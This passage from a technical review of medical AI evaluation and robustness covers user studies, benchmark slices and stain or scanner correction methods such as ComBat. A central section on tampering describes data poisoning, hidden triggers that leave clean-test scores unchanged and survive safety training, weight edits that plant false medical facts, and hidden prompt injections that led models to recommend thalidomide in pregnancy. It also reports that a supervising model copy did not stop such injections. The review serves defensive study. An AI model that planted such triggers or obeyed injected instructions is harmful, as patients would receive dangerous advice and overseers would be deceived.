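The study by Bean and colleagues is the strongest evidence that the score a model gets on its own can mislead. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of the ten cases to act out. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. The conversations took place between August and October 2024.

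| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole case | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models then suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were not good at picking the right ones. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a chatbot. Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

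The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The study also shows that examination questions and simulated patients are poor substitutes for testing with people. Models sometimes scored above 80% on examination questions about the same conditions, while their users scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but its results on each case were unrelated to those of real participants.

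Longer conversations also give the model more chances to make an error. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. If every reply had an independent 2% chance of containing a serious error, a ten-reply conversation would have an 18% chance of containing at least one. The tester should therefore score every reply and reveal the facts in different orders. In the headache case, the first message might be "I have a terrible headache, what can I take?" A good reply would ask how quickly the headache came on.

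The format of a test can also create failures. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), found that forcing the model to answer A, B, C or D caused some of the failures. More natural conversations raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but the reply warns against concluding that they fix the model's poor performance.

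Testing a model takes more than asking users whether they liked its answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. The study was tiny, but the problem is plausible because people who need medical advice often cannot tell whether it is right. Randomised trials are a better guide if they have the right comparison group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares three versions of an AI agent in the Google Health App that differ only in their instructions. This isolates the effect of the instructions, but showing whether the agent helps at all would require a group without it.

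### Ordinary, difficult and adversarial requests

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark, uses 525 tasks written by physicians instead of multiple-choice questions. The tasks cover consultations, research and medical writing. *RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training medical models, reports results for each of these three areas. The scores below are for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, before that training.

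| Slice | Tasks | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests in good faith | 256 | 0.521 |
| Difficult requests in good faith | 78 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial requests, framed to invite an unsafe or wrong answer | 191 | 0.030 |
| All | 525 | 0.291 |

The overall score does not show the almost complete failure on the adversarial slice. A developer could raise the overall score to 0.39 by improving only the ordinary slice, to about 0.72, so buyers should ask for all three figures. The adversarial requests come from the user, and malicious instructions hidden in a document need separate tests.

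Each task has a physician's list of criteria with points attached:

score = points for the criteria met / total of the positive points

In one task, a woman has had chest tightness for three hours, and her troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is rising but still within the normal range. An answer earns 10 points for recommending a third troponin test and loses 9 for confidently calling her low-risk. Qwen3.6-27B called her low-risk and advised sending her home, so it scored −9/10, or −0.9.

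Another language model, in this case GPT-5.5-Chat, grades each answer against the criteria. This makes it affordable to grade thousands of answers, but the grader can be wrong, and it checks only the listed criteria. Dai and colleagues' trained version of the model recommended the third test and scored 1.0, but it also stated that the woman had unstable angina until proven otherwise, which no criterion covered.

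A few grading errors could produce a small difference in scores. Training raised the adversarial score from 0.030 to 0.047, equivalent to about three more perfect answers out of 191. Physicians should regrade a sample from each slice, including answers that the grader marked as perfect.

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adjusts scores for length. On a scale of 0 to 100, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and answers below 2,000 gain points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. This removes an incentive to pad answers, but it also penalises those that need the extra length.

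### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Most of the models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and there is good evidence of progress since. After adjustment for answer length, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 in September 2026, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. Astra's answers were shorter, so the adjustment widened its lead, but only by about 2 points. The unadjusted scores were 68.2 and 57.2. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did modestly better than older ones, even under their stress tests.

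In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, with answers from older models and from other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. The reviewers rated the new model's answers highest across 3,500 responses. The most relevant improvement was that it less often failed to ask for context it needed. It also missed warning signs less often. Both were problems in the conversations from 2024. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product, so it would be worth repeating independently.

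The best GPT-5.6 configuration that Dai and colleagues tested identified the disease in only 39.9% of 2,452 hospital admissions involving rare diseases. These cases are much harder than typical examination questions, and the reference answers came from diagnosis codes, which can be wrong. Still, a model's accuracy on a hospital's own records is likely to be far below its accuracy on examinations.

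Better answers may also not lead to better decisions. Physicians who rate a response judge only its text, but many participants in the 2024 study left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though it had appeared on their screen. A newer model that asks better questions and offers fewer, clearer suggestions could plausibly fix much of this. Repeating the trial with a current model would test this directly, but it would need new cases because the original ten are now public.

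## Testing against deliberate tampering

People in the chatbot study left symptoms out of their messages without trying to mislead the model, but others may have a reason to mislead one, and they can search for the rare input that makes it fail. A test on typical cases will probably miss that input, so the tester has to consider who might tamper, what they could access and how much damage they could do.

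### Who might tamper, and where

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gave an early account of the motives for tampering, most of them financial. Some US clinics already bill insurers for more expensive services than they provided. If an insurer ran a melanoma classifier on a photograph before paying for a mole to be removed, a dishonest clinic could alter the photograph to get the claim approved. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measured an improvement. With a more sympathetic motive, a doctor might add certain phrases to a record to get software to approve an opioid that the patient badly needs.

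In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) add blackmailers and political actors to the list of possible attackers. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about sabotage by insiders, such as technicians whose ordinary work supplies training data.

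| Where | What the attacker does | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or changes examples | Everyone the model later serves |
| Shared model weights | Edits a file that other developers download | Users of every tool built on it |
| Inputs | Alters a scan or record before the model processes it | Usually one patient or claim |
| Documents | Hides instructions in a note or web page | Anyone whose assistant reads it |

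### Worst-case accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail. As in the threat-based specifications described earlier, the tester sets a limit, ε, on the size of the alteration, δ. Worst-case accuracy is the share of the n test cases that the model gets right on every permitted version:

A(ε) = (number of cases where f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n

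Testers cannot try every δ, so they usually bound worst-case accuracy instead. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 unaltered scans correctly. A search finds alterations that cause errors on 50 of those 90, and a mathematical proof rules out such alterations for another 25. Worst-case accuracy is then between 25% and 40%. A search alone gives only the upper bound, which a better search might lower.

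Tiny changes to an image can have large effects because they add up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. A simple model might multiply each number by +0.01 or −0.01 and add the results to get the log-odds of cancer. An attacker could then shift every number by 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the total. The log-odds would rise by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically change the log-odds by less than 0.02.

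An encoder computes many such sums in layer after layer, so a coordinated change can greatly shift the whole representation. Training fits the encoder to real images and does little to limit its response to patterns absent from them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites tests in which alterations of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI.

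### One noise pattern, several encoders

Those alterations can be tailored to each image, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, made a single faint noise pattern that works on almost any tile. They developed it using only the encoder UNI2-h, then added it to new tiles of colorectal tissue. Linear classifiers on several frozen encoders sorted the tiles into nine classes, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

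| Encoder | Accuracy on clean tiles | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Random noise of the same strength as the tampering had almost no effect. Virchow2 scores much better than Prov-GigaPath on PathoROB but lost far more accuracy under tampering, so robustness to differences between hospitals is no evidence of robustness to tampering.

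The pattern changes pixels by up to 20 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 20 times as much as in the cancer-imaging tests. The effect on whole slides was also smaller. The team made another pattern for the encoder inside SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about slides. This pattern lowered SlideChat's overall accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%. On one task, predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

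Wang and colleagues' pattern mostly scrambles the output, which a pathologist might notice. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly invisible changes to six types of medical image led various vision-language models to give wrong but clinically plausible diagnoses, which would be harder to catch.

### Poisoned text and hidden triggers

Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model learns something false. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), researchers trained their own language models on a standard collection of text. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 fake articles. Harmful output rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. That is a modest effect from changing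 0.001% of the data, and it is not direct evidence about any commercial chatbot. More worryingly, scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a shortcut that somebody has planted. The attacker adds training examples that pair a rare pattern with a wrong label, and the model behaves normally until the pattern appears. A simple classifier shows why this is hard to detect. Let t be 1 if the pattern is present and 0 otherwise:

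log-odds of disease = w · z + b + v · t

In every clean example, t is 0, so v has no effect on the prediction. Only the poisoned examples determine v, so adding more clean examples would not correct it. The score on a clean test set is the same whatever v is.

In a review of 41 studies, Abtahi and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Between 100 and 500 were often enough to compromise a model, and 250 images in a dataset of a million is only 0.025%. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory benchmarks, many of them not medical. In a real network, clean data may also partly overwrite the trigger, because the same parameters handle many patterns.

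An attacker can also edit a finished model without touching its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks. Retraining may not remove such tampering. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Anthropic in which hidden triggers survived standard safety training.

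### Instructions hidden in inputs

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. In half of them, software added hidden text to the patient's message instructing the model to make an unsafe recommendation, sometimes citing invented studies or guidelines. The models did so in 102 of these 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls.

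The researchers then tried to get three larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and all three models now have successors, but the result is bad enough to justify testing any new model the same way.

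The second experiment assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser had altered the message. Someone with that much control could also change the answer on the screen. The study is therefore better evidence that forged medical evidence misleads models than that tampering through the browser is dangerous. Documents are a more plausible route, because the attacker needs no access to the patient's device. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or take actions, instructions hidden in a clinical note or web page are often a more pressing risk than poisoning.

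### When ordinary processing does the damage

Some attacks use only changes that hospital equipment and software already make. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines three of them: uneven shading from the scanner, brightness and contrast settings in the display, and resizing and compression on export. For each image, the attack searches for the most damaging settings that keep structural similarity to the original at 0.8 or more. The table shows the accuracy of two vision-language models on sets of 200 images, half of them showing disease.

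| Change | BioMed-CLIP, MRI | BioMed-CLIP, X-ray | Rad-CLIP, MRI | Rad-CLIP, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Shading only | 75.5% | 61.0% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| Display only | 57.0% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 40.0% |
| Export only | 76.5% | 60.5% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| Most damaging option | 44.0% | 24.5% | 50.5% | 28.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of changes do more damage than single changes. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to. Its last row takes the worst result for each image from seven options, three of which are the single changes, so that row could hardly have shown less damage than the others.

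The overlap between accident and attack is more important, because someone investigating one of these images might be unable to tell whether a saboteur or a badly configured export had produced it. Finding damaging settings did not take much skill either. Trying settings at random and keeping the worst cut Rad-CLIP's accuracy on X-rays to 31.5%, nearly as low as the more sophisticated search did. Both figures describe the worst of many tries, so a hospital that wants to know how often its own settings cause errors needs the natural perturbation tests described earlier.

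### Defences and what they cost

Goh and colleagues want developers to document where their data and weights came from, and hospital security staff to verify this before a model is used. This takes time and may rule out useful data with poor records. It also does not stop an insider at an approved source from tampering with the data, and experts cannot read billions of words of training text. Checking the model's output is more practical. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that, in the vaccine-misinformation research, checking a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, though about one in five of the flagged statements was harmless.

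**Integrity checks.** Finlayson and colleagues suggested computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, when a machine captures an image. If anyone later changes a pixel, the hash no longer matches. Legitimate compression also changes the hash, so the hospital has to record a new one after each approved change. Hashing cannot detect that somebody photographed a mole from a misleading angle. For a model file, a matching hash shows that the hospital has the version the developer released, but not whether that version had already been tampered with.

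**Filters and detectors.** Wang and colleagues found that blurring the tiles removed most of their pattern's effect but also removed detail that pathologists need. They then made a new pattern that still worked after blurring. Another defence, which adds trained inputs to the encoder, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%. A small network trained to detect the pattern did much better, catching 99.7% of altered tiles. It would also flag about 131 of every 10,000 clean tiles, so an alarm should depend on the share of a slide's tiles that the network flags. A defence that works against an old attack may fail against a new one, so the tester should assume that the attacker knows about the defence.

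In **adversarial training**, the developer searches for damaging alterations and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned vision-language models fell to about 25% accuracy under attack, while adversarially trained models stayed accurate. The repeated searches slow training. According to the cancer-imaging review, the method also often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and rarely restores full performance under attack.

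**Certified bounds.** The proofs mentioned earlier usually cover only small alterations. If a model's log-odds can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, a prediction with log-odds of 3 cannot change class within a distance of 0.3. In the earlier MRI example, slightly brightening the whole scan moved it a distance of 25.6, so this guarantee would not cover that change. Making the model less sensitive extends the guarantee but can reduce accuracy. The proof also does not protect against poisoned training data.

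Goh and colleagues recommend giving a language model only the data and permissions its task requires, and having a clinician approve any change to a patient's record. This limits the damage even when an attack succeeds, but it slows the work, and the approval step helps only if the clinician actually checks the change. Asking another model to check is a poor substitute. When Clusmann and colleagues hid instructions in cancer images, GPT-4o's rate of missed lesions rose from 22% to 89%, and adding a second copy of the model as a supervisor did not solve the problem.

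### How much priority tampering deserves

This literature contains no confirmed attack of these kinds on a clinical AI model. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack in health care, only widespread manipulation of billing codes. The later experiments are simulations, and Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are not documented incidents.

This supports the view that natural shift, which causes failures without anyone intending them, should come first. Defences can also cause harm. If adversarial training lowers a cancer detector's sensitivity by one percentage point, the detector misses 10 more cancers in every 1,000. The training is worthwhile only if it prevents more misses from attacks than it adds. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that many supposed attacks resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's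 mistakes. If so, a defence that stopped the doctor from getting the opioid approved would hurt the patient.

The other side's best argument is that the damage could spread widely. A single noise pattern degraded several encoders, and hospitals build many tools on the same few encoders. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned foundation model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. They based this number on judgement rather than measurement, but they are right that the lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, because a poisoned model's errors could look like ordinary bias or drift.

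How much priority to give tampering tests depends mostly on who supplies the inputs and what the model is allowed to do. If a pathology department uses a model to sort its own slides and a pathologist reads them all, few people would gain from altering a slide, so most testing should cover differences in scanners and stains. An insurer's mole classifier needs worst-case tests before anyone relies on it, because its photographs come from clinics that profit from a particular answer. An assistant that reads outside documents and can change prescriptions also needs these tests, even if nobody has attacked one yet.

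## Making a model more robust

A developer who has found a weakness can change the training data, the images, the training objective, the encoder, the finished representation or how the model is set up at a new hospital. Changes later in this list need less retraining, but they cannot restore information that the encoder has already discarded.

### More varied data

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to train on data in which it no longer works. The added patients in the two-hospital example did this by making pneumonia equally common at both hospitals. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, a comparison of 19 models, suggests that the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume. Adding data from new hospitals is expensive, however, because someone has to obtain permission, scan the slides and label the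 cases.

Reweighting requires no new data. In the two-hospital example, the developer could count each of the 100 healthy patients from hospital A and the 100 pneumonia patients from hospital B nine times. The hospital would then no longer predict the diagnosis. But these 200 patients would carry half the total weight, so the model might memorise their peculiarities.

Cleaning the existing data can also help. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, checked a public archive of 1,224 tissue images and found 14 images filed both as normal and as cancer. They removed both copies of each, along with other duplicates, and kept near-identical images together when dividing the data. The AUC of an ordinary model rose from 0.894 to 0.909. This was slightly more than the gain from a new training method, although the new division of the data may account for part of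 the rise.

### Augmentation and stain normalisation

Augmentation alters the training images at random so that the model learns to tolerate such changes. To vary the staining, the software separates the dyes as described earlier and multiplies the amount of each by a random factor, for example between 0.95 and 1.05. Stain normalisation instead shifts every image towards one reference palette. Augmentation adds no work once the model is in use, but normalisation has to run on every new slide and can fail if the slide looks very different from the reference.

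Hua and Zhou compared the two approaches on simulated hospitals. They divided the archive into five groups, gave four of them a different artificial stain, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth.

| Treatment of colour | Average AUC on the unseen group |
|---|---|
| Mild augmentation | 0.894 |
| Strong augmentation | 0.894 |
| Reinhard normalisation | 0.883 |
| Macenko normalisation | 0.865 |
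| Vahadane normalisation | 0.827 |

Normalisation probably did worse because colour carries information about the disease. A simple classifier given only colour statistics reached an AUC of 0.725. Cancerous tissue tends to take up more haematoxylin, and normalising images to a common palette removes part of that difference. The test replaced augmentation with normalisation, so it does not show whether using both would help.

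Neither approach deals with differences in focus, resolution or file compression. Both are also unsuitable when the amount of stain is itself the finding, as in tests that stain a particular protein.

### Penalising the hospital and protecting the worst group

Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict the hospital from the representation. The encoder learns to help the disease classifier and hinder the hospital classifier:

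encoder's loss = disease loss − λ × hospital loss

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs data from at least two hospitals, labelled by hospital. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) applied it to a small network placed after a frozen encoder, so the encoder did not need retraining. Zhang reports that the hospital became much harder to predict, while disease classification stayed as good or improved.

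The penalty can do harm when hospital and disease are correlated. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, supply equal numbers of tiles, and 90% of A's tiles and 10% of B's show tumours. Even if the representation contained only the correct diagnosis, a classifier could use it to identify the hospital for 90% of tiles. To reduce this accuracy to chance, 50%, the encoder would have to discard the diagnosis as well.

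Worst-group training minimises the average loss in the group where that loss is highest. A group might be the healthy patients at hospital A. In the pneumonia example, the model that used only the hospital was wrong for 10% of patients overall but wrong for all the healthy patients at A. The model that used the sign in the lungs was wrong for 20% of patients in every group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, so it favours the first model, while worst-group training favours the second.

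The method lowers average accuracy on the development data. It also needs enough patients in each group, since a few wrong labels in a small group can dominate training. If one hospital supplied every case of the disease and no healthy patients, the method cannot protect accuracy for healthy patients from that hospital.

### Training on matched images

If a laboratory scans the same slide on two machines, any difference between the images is technical. Training on such pairs can therefore teach a model to ignore technical differences, even when hospitals treat very different patients.

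In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) kept eight encoders frozen and trained only the model on top, adding two penalties to its usual loss. The first pulls together representations of the same piece of tissue on different scanners and pushes apart representations of different patients. The second penalises differences between the final predictions for matching slides. The study used 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients with bowel cancer, and the comparison models were trained on the same images without the penalties.

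The researchers tested the models on 2,875 patients, each with one slide prepared and scanned in Britain and another stained in Norway and scanned on up to five machines. For six of the encoders, ordinary models put two slides from the same patient in the same survival class 90% to 93% of the time. With the penalties, agreement rose above 95%. Accuracy was similar or better, which matters because a model that put every patient in the same class would also have perfect agreement. The AUC of the Virchow2-based models rose from 0.64 to 0.73 for predicting whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes.

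Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. The best strength ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, so a developer needs separate data to choose it.

### Fine-tuning the encoder itself

An encoder trained to ignore differences between scanners can benefit every tool built on it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, published in November 2026, describes SPECTRA, a method for training such an encoder. SPECTRA uses 91 images of a block containing 46 types of human tissue, with one image for each combination of 13 staining recipes and seven scanners. Software aligned the images so that each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them.

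At each training step, SPECTRA picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations. The encoder has to match each tile from one combination with the tile from the same location in the other. In simplified form, the loss for tile i is

−log [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)]

where s_ij is the similarity between tile i and candidate j, the sum covers all 900 candidates, and τ is a constant of 0.07. An encoder that guessed would have a loss of ln 900, or about 6.8. Recognising the scanner would not reduce this, because all the candidates come from the same scanner. In Bouaziz and Chebouba's training on chest X-rays, by contrast, recognising the archive ruled out half of the candidates.

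SPECTRA trains added components that amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters. It raised the average robustness index on PathoROB for all seven encoders tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Filiot and colleagues had reported similar gains in July 2026 from fine-tuning ten encoders, whose mean index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows the five encoders that both studies used.

| Encoder | Before | After SPECTRA | After the July method |
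|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

SPECTRA's index gains are somewhat overstated because its developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. This probably explains little of the improvement, since two pilot runs differed by at most 0.007. Still, results on benchmarks not used for that decision are better evidence. Across 38 whole-slide tasks, the mean AUC rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

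However, calibration error increased for four of the seven encoders, and for three of them the increase exceeded the variation between training runs. On one set of TCGA tiles, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The encoders may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores, or they may have lost information about real biology, and the experiments do not show which. Images with different stains come from neighbouring sections, which do not contain exactly the same cells, so SPECTRA may teach an encoder to ignore some real differences.

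Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance. Their overall rankings support this, but in their detailed results calibration worsened for five of the ten encoders, mostly by small amounts. Their paper does not disclose the training method, so other groups cannot reproduce it or check whether PathoROB influenced it. They have released two of the fine-tuned encoders, which anyone can test.

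Developers without matched images can instead fine-tune with strong augmentation. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* and found fewer traces of the source dataset, but they claim only that the new representations may be more robust.

### ComBat, step by step

ComBat corrects representations after the encoder has produced them. Its developers introduced it in 2007 for measurements of gene activity, and researchers now also use it for medical images. *Mitigating Interobserver Variability in Radiomics with ComBat* gives its simplest form, which treats each entry of the representation separately:

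y = α + γ + δ × ε

Here y is the value for one patient or tile, α is the overall average, γ is the hospital's shift, δ is its scale and ε is the remaining variation. The correction has four steps:

1. Calculate the overall average, α.
2. Estimate each hospital's shift and scale.
3. Adjust these estimates using the pattern across all the entries, which makes them more stable when a hospital has few patients.
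4. Replace each value with (y − α − γ) / δ + α.

Suppose the overall average is 10. Hospital A has a shift of +3 and a scale of 2, while hospital B has a shift of −3 and a scale of 1. A value of 17 from A becomes (17 − 10 − 3) / 2 + 10 = 12. A value of 9 from B becomes (9 − 10 + 3) / 1 + 10, which is also 12.

ComBat takes little computation and doesn't change the encoder, but it needs data from every hospital. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI (2025)* cites recommended minimums of 20 people per site for one type of MRI and 30 for PET scans, and warns against using the method as a black box. Because ComBat treats each entry separately, it can also miss technical traces in combinations of entries. *DeepComBat* uses a neural network to correct brain-imaging data, and classifiers were less able to identify the source of the data after this correction than after the other methods tested.

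Filiot and colleagues infer that any such correction may be incomplete, because adjusting the final output removes only part of the problem. Although the scanner's effect on H-Optimus-0 looks like a simple shift, which ComBat could remove, fine-tuning the encoder improved its ability to match tissue across scanners throughout its layers, not only at the end.

### How the correction can erase the disease

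ComBat adjusts a hospital's high average in the same way whether the scanner caused it or the hospital has more patients with cancer. In the earlier example of batch correction, subtracting each hospital's average shrank the difference between A's tumours and B's normal tiles from 2 units to 0.4.

The correction reduces the original difference d to d × (1 − V) when the hospitals supply equal numbers of tiles and have opposite proportions of tumours. Here V is Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the association between hospital and diagnosis.

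| V | Tumours at A | Tumours at B | Difference left between A's tumours and B's normal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Tumour and normal tiles from the same hospital still differ by 2 units, but there are fewer such pairs to learn from as V rises, and none at V = 1.

*Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* tested whether RNA in blood platelets could be used to detect breast cancer, but the hospitals had supplied different proportions of patients and healthy controls. Correcting the data with ComBat removed the grouping by hospital, and the classifier's AUC was only 0.59. With another correction the AUC was 0.80, but the samples still grouped by hospital, so that figure may be inflated and the test's true performance remains unclear.

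The usual solution is to give ComBat the diagnoses as well, so that it accounts for the difference between ill and healthy people when it estimates the hospital's shift. In the example, this would recover the scanner's effect correctly as long as both hospitals had some ill and some healthy people. It cannot work at V = 1. *Site effects how-to and when* explains that variation fully shared by site and disease cannot be assigned to either.

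Using the diagnoses creates another problem, because a new patient's diagnosis is what the model is supposed to predict. If a tester corrects the test data using the true labels, information about those labels leaks into the corrected data. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines (2024)* found that this leakage produced the improvements attributed to ComBat when sites had different proportions of each class. Its alternative method corrects each case several times, assuming a different label each time, and learns from the differences between the results. The method performed about as well as the leaking methods without using the true label.

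The same step can make research findings look stronger than they are. *Simulating ComBat* generated DNA data with no real effects. With 48 samples unevenly divided between batches, one version of ComBat produced an average of about 109,000 false discoveries.

### ComBat in 48 configurations

In September 2026, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested whether ComBat protects the diagnosis of whole slides (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*). They ran all 48 combinations of six frozen encoders, four datasets and two aggregators for tile representations, each with and without ComBat. Every dataset had two classes and slides from two centres.

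As in PathoROB's test for wrong diagnoses, the researchers raised V in the training data and tested every model on balanced slides. They raised V from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and repeated each setting with ten random selections of training slides in each of five divisions of the data.

Their score, the AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. With five equally spaced levels, it is

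AUCC = 0.25 × (B₀/2 + B₀.₂₅ + B₀.₅ + B₀.₇₅ + B₁/2)

where each B is the balanced accuracy at that V. A model with accuracies of 95%, 93%, 90%, 80% and 55% would score 84.5. The score therefore rewards both high accuracy and slow decline.

Accuracy fell as V rose across models and datasets, so the centre signature affects the final diagnosis. CONCH had the highest average score, 85.0 with the simpler aggregator, ABMIL. ABMIL scored higher than the more complex TransMIL with five of the six encoders, and averaged 1.2 points higher across all six. ComBat lowered the score in 34 configurations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points.

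| Dataset | Raised by ComBat | Lowered by ComBat | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 (lymph nodes) | 9 | 3 | +1.6 |
| AI4SKIN (skin) | 2 | 10 | −0.9 |
| TCGA-NSCLC (lung) | 2 | 10 | −0.9 |
| TCGA-BRCA (breast) | 1 | 11 | −2.3 |

The individual changes ranged from +7.8 points for CONCH on CAMELYON16 to −8.5 for KEEP on TCGA-BRCA. The TCGA-BRCA result deserves some caution because the dataset has only 39 slides of the rarer cancer. The paper does not state whether ComBat received the class labels. If it did not, the loss of biological signal shown above is a likely explanation for the drop. The combined score cannot show whether ComBat helped at high V and hurt at low V.

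The repairs tested with PathoROB did better, substantially reducing errors caused by the hospital, according to BIFOLD. The tests differ in several ways:

- PathoROB classifies single tiles, while Carretero and colleagues trained an aggregator on whole slides.
- PathoROB's robustness index uses balanced sets, on which batch correction does little harm.
- The AUCC falls if a correction removes useful biology, even when it also removes the hospital. The robustness index measures only their relative influence.
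- PathoROB also tried stain normalisation, which Carretero and colleagues deliberately left out.

Balance cannot be the whole explanation, because PathoROB's test for wrong diagnoses also raises V. The tissue may matter too. ComBat usually helped on lymph-node slides, where many encoders also have their lowest PathoROB scores. Removing a hospital effect may be worth losing some biological information only if the effect is strong. A developer should therefore test ComBat on the intended task before adopting it.

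### Adapting to a new hospital

A hospital can sometimes adjust its data to fit an existing model. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* used a form of ComBat to align brain measurements from new sites with the model's training data. This requires scans from the new site but no retraining. But if the new site treats sicker patients, the alignment can make them look healthier, so it has to account for differences in age and diagnosis.

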